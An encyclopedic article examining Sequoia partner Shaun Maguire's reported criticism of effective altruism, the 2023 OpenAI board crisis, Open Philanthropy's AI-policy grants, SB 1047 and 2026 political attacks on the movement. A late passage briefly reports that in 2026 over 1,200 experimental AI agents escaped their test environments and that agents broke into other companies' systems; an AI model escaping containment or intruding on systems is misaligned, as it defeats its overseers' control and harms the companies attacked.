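# Shaun Maguire's criticism of effective altruism's influence on AI policy

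## Who Shaun Maguire is and what he has said about effective altruism

Shaun Maguire (born 1985) is an American venture capitalist and a partner at Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known firms. He became known for leading Sequoia's investments in Elon Musk's companies, and he has a large following on X for his political posts. He is also mentioned among the technology investors who turned against effective altruism from about 2023. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it made AI risk one of its main causes. Investors in this group argued that effective altruists had caused the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the movement's donors had bought influence over AI policy.

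No dated, checkable post or interview in which Maguire criticises effective altruism has come to light. Arguments against the movement have meanwhile spread from investors' social media into government. Forlini reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

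### Career and standing

Maguire presents his younger self as a bored outsider. In *Shaun Maguire*, his profile on Sequoia Capital's website, he recalls having a 1.8 grade average in tenth grade, getting an F in algebra II and spending ten hours a day in hacker chat rooms. He later earned a mathematics degree from the University of Southern California, master's degrees from Stanford and Caltech, and a physics doctorate from Caltech, on quantum gravity. He also worked for a couple of years as a contractor for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, including three months in Afghanistan in 2012.

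Meanwhile, Maguire co-founded Expanse, a cybersecurity company with many customers in the American military and intelligence agencies. Palo Alto Networks bought it for $1.25 billion, according to his official biography, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Shaun Maguire*. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Shaun Maguire*, dates the sale to 2020 and his move to Sequoia to 2019. He was previously a partner at GV, Google's venture arm, where he co-led investments in the payments company Stripe and the quantum computing company IonQ. Maguire says he owes the Sequoia job to Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, who told Sequoia to hire him after another fund that wanted him called Collison for a reference.

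Maguire led Sequoia's investments in SpaceX, X and Musk's AI company xAI. The firm says it first invested in SpaceX in 2019, X in 2022 and xAI in 2024. Sequoia put $800 million into Musk's buyout of X, according to *X, xAI, SpaceX*, Sourcery's notes to an interview with Maguire. *The Musk Whisperer*, Margaux MacColl's profile of him for The Information, describes him as a crucial but controversial figure at the firm and attributes much of his influence there to his relationship with Musk.

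In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, also named Maguire to its Science, Technology and Innovation Board, a new advisory body formed from two older ones. The board's first assignments concern a missile test range in the Pacific and how the department delivers and secures software. The seat gives Maguire access to defence officials, but none of those assignments concerns the rules for companies that build AI models.

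In *Don't Cancel Shaun Maguire But Please Stop Making Us Listen to Him*, a column for the technology newsletter Newcomer, Dotan argues that Maguire's political opinions are ordinary and get attention only because he is a Sequoia partner. Maguire has somewhat more authority on AI, since he has technical training and has invested large sums in AI companies. That background is relevant to disputes over what the technology can do, but much less relevant to why OpenAI's directors acted as they did or what a foundation's grants achieved in Washington.

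### Effective altruism, AI risk and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, among a few philosophers at Oxford and among analysts in the United States who had begun comparing charities by their results. Its founding idea was that charities differ enormously in what they achieve per dollar, so a donor who compares them can do far more good than one who gives out of habit. Much of the early money went to the global poor. Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how large a problem is, how many people already work on it and how much further effort would help. Some "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate most of the pay. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known of these donors until his company collapsed in 2022.

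The same reasoning led many in the movement to focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They calculate the expected value of reducing such a risk by multiplying what is at stake by the change in probability that an action brings about. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation, and the number is vastly larger if future generations count too. The risks they took up included nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Gulf Times, in an article on OpenAI written soon after Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in November 2023, traced the field of AI safety to this interest in existential risk. The weakness of the argument is that nobody can measure the chance that AI destroys humanity, or how far a given grant reduces it, so the calculation can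 make a judgement look more precise than it is. Effective altruists generally accept that the numbers are rough and reply that a rough estimate is better than ignoring the danger.

Most of the money behind that judgement came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy*, the grantmaker began late that year as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in 2017. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its work always extended beyond AI, and Open Philanthropy described its range as global catastrophic risks, scientific research, policy advocacy, and global health and development.

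Open Philanthropy paid for a large share of the effective altruism movement's work, including many AI safety groups (research and advocacy organisations that work to reduce severe harm from advanced AI), but it did not answer to the movement or speak for it. Its grants are therefore evidence of what its staff and funders wanted, and only weak evidence of what effective altruists in general wanted. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI safety grants as co-chief executive, married Daniela Amodei in 2017, and she later co-founded Anthropic, which competes with both OpenAI and xAI. An investor in a rival company has an obvious reason to scrutinise that connection.

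### The record of his statements

Maguire may well have studied effective altruism closely, but news reports, profiles and interview notes contain no dated remark by him on it, Open Philanthropy, the OpenAI board, AI safety groups or AI regulation. According to Dotan, he told the podcaster Jack Altman, Sam Altman's brother, that he felt morally obliged to post about politics and that the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 had prompted him to do so. The attack came about six weeks before the OpenAI board crisis, so the timing is consistent with him joining the backlash against effective altruism that autumn, but doesn't show that he did.

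He comes closest to the subject when he talks about his investments. In the Sourcery interview, he explains why he and his colleague Andrew Reed backed Harmonic, a company that trains AI to do mathematics. Harmonic combines reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by being rewarded for success, with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. The approach appeals to investors because it might match the leading labs' mathematical reasoning for a fraction of their spending. Someone could share this view of where AI is going and who can afford to build it whether they favoured strict safety rules or none.

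Maguire may still have criticised the movement. Posts on X are hard to search and easy to delete, and much of what investors say there is in replies or live audio. According to The Information, Maguire often posted several times a day in October 2023. The Information's profile and Dotan's column cover his posts on Israel and American politics and his closeness to Musk, so a passing remark about effective altruism could easily have gone unreported.

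The gap matters because "criticism of effective altruism" can mean very different things. A critic may say that the warnings about AI are insincere, a cover for companies that want regulation to keep competitors out. That claim needs evidence of what people intended. Another critic may accept that the warnings are sincere but object that a few donors have funded too many of the voices in the debate, which can be checked against grant records. A third may say that effective altruists forecast badly, or that they make poor directors and even poorer legislators. Without a text, it is impossible to tell which of these Maguire believes, what evidence he would offer, or whether his view has changed. There is also no basis for saying that he influenced other investors or anyone in government on the question. Any argument made by another investor has to be attributed to that investor by name.

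No reply from an effective altruist addressed to Maguire by name has surfaced either. Dotan's column harshly criticizes him by name, but over other political issues, and it never mentions effective altruism.

### The interests that bear on his view

Maguire's financial position is much better documented than his opinions. Partners in venture firms normally take a share of their funds' profits, so he stands to gain or lose money from AI policy, whatever he thinks of it.

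Sequoia Capital's most obvious financial interest is in xAI, which trains the kind of large models that safety legislation targets. Sequoia now lists xAI as acquired and SpaceX as publicly traded. It has also held a stake in OpenAI since 2021, and the board's dismissal of Altman put the value of that stake in immediate doubt. An investor in that position had reason to be angry with the board, whatever the board's motives were.

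FTX is a more awkward case. Sequoia put about $214 million into the exchange and told its investors in November 2022 that it had written the whole sum down to zero. Weeks earlier, the firm had published a long, admiring profile of Bankman-Fried on its website, in which his effective altruism was a large part of the appeal. A Sequoia partner might resent the movement for its association with the fraud, and might also find it more comfortable to blame the movement than the firm's own checks on the company. Both are guesses in Maguire's case, since neither FTX nor OpenAI appears among the investments listed under his name.

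Other holdings give him different incentives. His list includes Safe Superintelligence, a lab whose only declared product is a safe superintelligent system. Sequoia first backed it in 2024. One of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, voted as an OpenAI director to dismiss Altman. The list also includes Irregular, which works on the security of advanced AI systems and would probably gain customers from stricter rules.

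The Gulf Times listed Musk, along with Bankman-Fried and the investor Peter Thiel, among the Silicon Valley figures who believed in effective altruism and took up AI safety as a cause. "Believed in" is probably too strong for Musk, who has praised the movement's ideas without belonging to it. But he has warned for years that AI could end humanity, and in 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, including xAI. Because xAI's own founder supported the bill, a stake in the company is poor evidence that Maguire opposed it.

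## Did effective altruists cause the OpenAI board crisis?

Effective altruists played a large part in the OpenAI board crisis, but there is little evidence that they removed Altman to slow AI down. Two of the four directors who voted against him had ties to the movement, and the vote would have failed if either had not supported it. Three of the four have since testified, and all three said they could not trust what Altman told them. The accusation that the directors wanted to slow AI down comes from investors other than Maguire.

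### How four people could dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Training large models soon cost more than it could raise in donations, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. OpenAI (2019) explained that the company's first duty was to the OpenAI charter, which commits OpenAI to making artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people) benefit everyone. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. They also signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

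By November 2023, OpenAI was reportedly worth $80 billion or more. Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a board seat, and venture firms including Sequoia had no say either. Confino (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did. OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can, so they could only apply pressure by withholding money or, in Microsoft's case, computing power.

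The board had six members that month.

| Director | Position | Tie to effective altruism | Vote on dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None known | Took no part |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | None known | Took no part |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | No formal tie | For |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | No formal tie | For |
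| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Formerly worked at Open Philanthropy | For |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism | For |

These ties were public, and the movement had been connected to the board for years. Karnofsky, whose Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to OpenAI, was already a director in 2019, alongside McCauley and Altman. D'Angelo also sat on the board of Moskovitz's company, Asana, but that was a business connection.

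The four voted on November 16, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and announced the decision the next day. The board had six members, so a majority required four votes, and any one of the four could have stopped the decision. The board had been larger until several directors left earlier that year for unrelated reasons. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He agreed that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The timing therefore depended at least as much on those departures as on anyone's philosophy.

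### The investors' argument

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, made the accusation in a column for The Information that week. He called effective altruism the directors' religion and said they had misapplied it, setting back the benefits of AI. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on X that if this was a coup by effective altruists and AI safety advocates, they had just destroyed about $80 billion of value.

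They reasoned, roughly, that directors with ties to effective altruism feared fast AI development and removed Altman because he was speeding it up. They concluded that people who would wreck a valuable company over such a fear should have no authority over AI.

The premise about the directors' fears was reasonable. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and criticised OpenAI for feeding the hype around AI. The claim about motive also had some early support. The day after the dismissal, Sutskever told staff it had been necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took him to mean that Altman was moving too fast, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. OpenAI had just announced customised chatbots, a first step towards AI agents, and their release had reportedly infuriated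 Sutskever. But Sutskever, the director most visibly worried about speed that week, had no formal tie to effective altruism.

### Why the directors said they acted

The board's only public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Two executives then ruled out a safety dispute. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff there had been a breakdown in communication. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Shear had argued for slower AI development, so he had no obvious reason to be embarrassed by a safety motive. But he was new to the job and depended on what the directors told him.

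In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, they found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

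That finding directly contradicts the investors' account, but OpenAI never published the full report, and a company selling AI products had good reason to want safety ruled out as a cause. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, complained at his trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The lawyers also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) took this to mean that the board should not have fired him, but the lawyers found only that it did not have to.

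Several of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's suit against OpenAI. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Another complaint, which Field and Lopatto (2026) listed as a main reason for the dismissal, was that Altman had not been open about his interest in an OpenAI startup fund.

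McCauley gave a similar account. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them.

Both women were defending their own decision, so the testimony of the two witnesses without ties to effective altruism matters more. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He later signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return, which he said he did to save the company, but when he testified under oath he did not withdraw the memo's account. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej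 Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

They were not fully independent witnesses, though. Sutskever admitted that much of his memo came from Murati and that he hadn't checked her stories with the other people involved. Altman told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict does not settle who was right in November 2023.

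Both explanations apply to the quarrel over Toner's paper. The paper, which was about AI safety, started the quarrel, but Altman's conduct during it turned the directors against him. Altman thought the paper harmed OpenAI and began talking to other directors about replacing Toner. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported her removal. Then the directors compared notes. Altman had told one of them that McCauley wanted Toner to go, which McCauley had not said. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he had been ham-fisted but had not tried to manipulate the board.

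### Where safety came into it

The directors thought Altman had misled them about safety, among other things. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The release of GPT-4 in India was one of the board's red flags, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's opinion on whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through such a review.

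McCauley said the board was losing control of the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to 97.9 WEVE.

None of this amounts to a plan to slow AI down. A director who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could still object to a chief executive misreporting a safety review. A director who thinks AI might end humanity would probably object more strongly and accept more damage to the company to correct the problem. Effective altruism plausibly had this effect on Toner and McCauley, although neither has said so.

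The events after Altman's dismissal are better evidence for the critics. OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if he didn't return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed with her. That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner testified that she had thought it worth considering among other difficult options.

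The talks show what the directors were prepared to do once they were in trouble, but they are much weaker evidence of why the directors dismissed Altman. To a suspicious investor, the talks look like a handover to a rival with close ties to the movement, and Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky's wife, was on the call. But Sutskever could not say which side made the first approach, and the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. OpenAI had also said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

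### Replies and self-criticism

Defenders of the movement point out that half the votes to dismiss Altman came from people with no formal tie to it. The testimony strengthens this reply, because Sutskever began the process, wrote the memo and wanted Altman gone. He thought the person who had asked him for the memo was most likely D'Angelo. D'Angelo kept his seat after Altman returned, while Toner and McCauley resigned. If voting for the dismissal showed that someone was unfit to oversee AI, it should have counted against D'Angelo too. But the movement still shares responsibility, because the two directors without such ties could not have removed Altman on their own.

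Defenders also object that people settled on the story of a coup by effective altruists before anyone outside the boardroom knew the facts. Khosla and Armstrong made their accusations within days, and The Wall Street Journal soon wrote that the firing had shown the movement's influence and that Altman's return had shown its limits. WilmerHale's findings came almost four months after the firing, Toner's fuller account after six months, and the sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026. The directors were partly to blame, because they refused to explain themselves even to their own executives. More than 700 of about 750 employees threatened to leave.

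Scott Alexander responded to the wider attack on effective altruism in a November 28, 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*. He complained that people seemed to know only that the movement had endorsed Bankman-Fried and bungled the OpenAI coup. He pointed to its charitable record, including an estimated 200,000 lives saved, mostly through global health work. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole movement because of one boardroom fight. It doesn't show whether effective altruists make good directors of an AI company, because that job requires different skills from distributing malaria nets.

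Some of the harshest criticism of the board's silence came from people sympathetic to the board. In online discussions that November, several could not understand why the directors had said nothing, when each plausible explanation that leaked seemed to win them some support. One EA Forum user was kinder, arguing in a widely shared comment that Altman had built OpenAI and its unusual board himself, so the directors had good reason to trust him until very late and had to move fast once they stopped.

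By most accounts, the directors moved too fast. WilmerHale found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner conceded at the trial that they had not looked at his personnel file or consulted Microsoft. Murati, whose complaints had helped start the crisis, said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. These failings make a stronger case against the directors than the one investors made at the time, and that case does not depend on what any director believed about existential risk.

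Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, was more troubled by the outcome. Altman had told audiences in 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord said in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023). Toner and McCauley came to a similar view. They argued in The Economist in May 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024), which leaves the job to governments.

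## Does effective altruist money steer AI policy?

Effective altruist money has given AI safety groups access to the people who write AI policy in the United States. People backed by that money helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's SB 1047, neither of which is in force today. There is far less evidence that the donors told them what to write.

Accusing effective altruist donors of steering AI policy involves four claims: that they gave money, that the money put people or ideas close to lawmakers, that those people did what the donors wanted, and that policy came out differently as a result. Critics can document the first two well but mostly infer the last two.

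### The grants and the access they brought

Open Philanthropy published most of its grants, so its funding is easy to trace. Politico collected the main grants in its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy grants | Role in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million set aside in 2022 | Pays technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |
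| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million in April 2023 for AI risk; $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity | Think tank that advises the federal government |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million before its 2019 launch; $42 million in 2021 | Think tank whose experts testify to Congress |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Research and advocacy group whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 |

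Horizon is the most direct of these routes into government. Open Philanthropy effectively created it, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. American law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. By October 2023 Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

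Jason Matheny connects several of the other grants. He was CSET's founding director, served in Biden's White House and then became head of RAND, where he could spend both 2023 grants at his discretion. While in the White House, he brought in CSET's Ben Buchanan, who helped design limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary but that the government reimbursed it every month. Horizon's donors, by contrast, pay for its fellows.

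Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls Horizon's arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows can work on bills in which their funder has a stake. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answers that Congress needs technical staff, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. He also points out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellowships. Congress does lack technical staff, which also explains how one donor could gain so much influence.

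### Did the recipients do as the donors wished?

Zwetsloot said the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing them. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 weakens these answers somewhat. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

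The fellows' later work has been mixed. Some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Two worked on export controls, which many effective altruists favour, as do national security hawks with no interest in the movement. Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies paid two AI staffers in Rounds's office, according to a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Rounds told reporters in December 2023 that he would not significantly slow American companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. He also said that AI-made biological weapons kept him up at night. His staffers may have contributed to this worry, but they had not persuaded him to support strict regulation.

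The match between funder and recipient was closer at RAND. In April 2023, the month of the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the document was not yet final, that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict rules stop any funder from influencing its analysis.

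Hiday's answer is believable, because Politico described both Alstott and Matheny as well-known effective altruists, and nobody would have had to tell them to worry about AI. Donors often back people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged in Buchanan's case. But that backing still makes one side of an argument louder. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that plenty of people in technology disagreed with the movement but had no money or organisations to put the opposing case. This is a better criticism than the claim that donors gave orders, and it doesn't assume anyone behaved improperly.

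Nancy Connell, a biosecurity specialist, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pushed staff to frame problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks. Several other critics would speak only anonymously because they feared losing funding. Their fear suggests how dependent a small field had become on that funding, though it isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy punished anyone.

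Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said he did not want to downplay real disagreement among experts. He said people had dismissed the organization's pandemic work as speculative too, until COVID arrived.

### What changed in Washington

Biden's October 2023 executive order is the strongest evidence that any of this altered policy. Its fourth section required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Politico later reported that Alstott and colleagues at RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for that section. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter published by the committee (2024) that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. RAND's spokesman said the organization had provided initial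 recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz was a hostile source. In the same letter, he accuses RAND of helping the government censor social media and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. But anyone can check the overlap by comparing the testimony with the order. The overlap does not prove that RAND originated the ideas, since Alstott testified about six weeks before Biden signed the order, and officials may already have settled on much of the text. No document has surfaced in which Open Philanthropy asks for a provision. Even so, RAND had just taken Open Philanthropy's money to study AI risk when it helped write federal AI policy, and the critics were right to find that important.

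The effect didn't last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress never passed the licensing regime that Alstott and Matheny wanted. Many lawmakers had never been persuaded. In November 2023, an advocate from the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, pressed Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models. Lieu was noncommittal, and later wondered aloud why such groups never asked him to regulate facial recognition.

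### SB 1047

Investors made the argument about effective altruist influence most directly over SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to test whether models that cost over $100 million to train could cause critical harm, and to put safeguards in place. Its three sponsors were the lobbying arm of CAIS, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office.

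Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things". Y Combinator and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz both campaigned against the bill, which Andreessen Horowitz said would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment. Maguire is not on record about the bill.

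Before the legislature's final vote, the policy writer Dean Ball made the case at length in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, for Pirate Wires, a technology publication with close ties to the venture firm Founders Fund. He wrote that CAIS, which by then had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, had drafted the bill "in all but name". Dan Hendrycks, who leads CAIS, had also co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the law. After Pirate Wires wrote about it, he said he would divest. Ball added that the movement had known Wiener for years through housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want more homes built, including $500,000 to one that sponsored a Wiener housing bill.

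Scott Alexander gave the losing side's account on Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill. He says Wiener became interested after attending informal discussions about AI in San Francisco, and after someone asked Alexander's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to Wiener. Alexander agrees that the sponsors shaped much of the bill. But he says that Economic Security California Action had no connection to effective altruism and wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, which went into the same bill. He also lists backers that were clearly not Open Philanthropy projects, including Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. When supporters and opponents agreed on a neutral wording for a poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

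The two accounts differ more in tone than on the facts. In both, people from the movement reached Wiener early and CAIS had a large part in drafting the bill. Ball is persuasive when he says that legislators turned to such groups because few others had shown up. His housing argument is much weaker, since Wiener already championed new housing and would have welcomed that money whatever its donors thought about AI. Ball also wrote that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed the bill, which the poll and the endorsements contradict. But he had a fair reply about the actors, writing after the veto that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI.

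The companies' positions on SB 1047 don't fit the theory that safety rules are a plot by the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener amended it.

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Alexander thinks this was a pretext and that Newsom was doing a favor for wealthy allies, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign. He has no direct evidence for that and is inferring influence from money and friendship, much as Ball does with Wiener. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill of Wiener's, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish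 their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The attacks of 2026

The accusation reached the top of the federal government in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, said organisations linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules which would handicap the country. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

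Later that month, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the adviser accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he is not a member. Much of what Axios described from the memo is about shrimp, foreigners and machine minds, which may embarrass the movement but has no bearing on whether its grants changed a law.

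Forlini reported that opponents of regulation were using the attacks to discredit public worry about AI. If so, the tactic was not working. In a Politico poll that month, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Grants to think tanks are unlikely to explain that figure, especially after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, tried to show that effective altruists had exploited one of those break-ins. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) starts its account on July 21, when OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environments. Lieu introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" two days later. On July 28, 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed an open letter asking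 the government to slow down automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

Wang's evidence of a plan consists of timing and personal connections. One of Guidelight's leaders had an EA Forum account and had worked for a charity that took FTX money. The other had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so that connection is weak evidence of a campaign against it. Some of the financial evidence is stronger. Wang reports that Anthropic was among the largest sources of campaign contributions for Lieu and for Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced his own bill the same day. But Lieu had resisted the safety groups' lobbying in 2023, and he gave the escape as his reason for acting. Advocates in every field have proposals ready for when something goes wrong. To show that this was more than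 ordinary lobbying, Wang would need messages or instructions, or at least a participant's account of the plan.

The movement has been slow to reply. In November, AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) said it faced accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. Some people close to the movement have distanced themselves from it. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the label, and Ozzie Gooen, a regular writer on the EA Forum, thought Anthropic's distancing was safer for both sides. He had also heard several reports of people being refused AI policy jobs because of their past in the movement. If those reports are right, an effective altruist background now keeps people out of some of the jobs that the grants once helped them get.

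### Who spends more

Each side says the other has more money, and which side is right depends on what is counted. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It said that more than $611 million had gone to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's article on these figures deceptive. The larger totals almost certainly include a lot of spending on other causes, such as global health. Even the $611 million combines campaign donations with grants to nonprofits, so it can't be compared directly with a lobbying budget.

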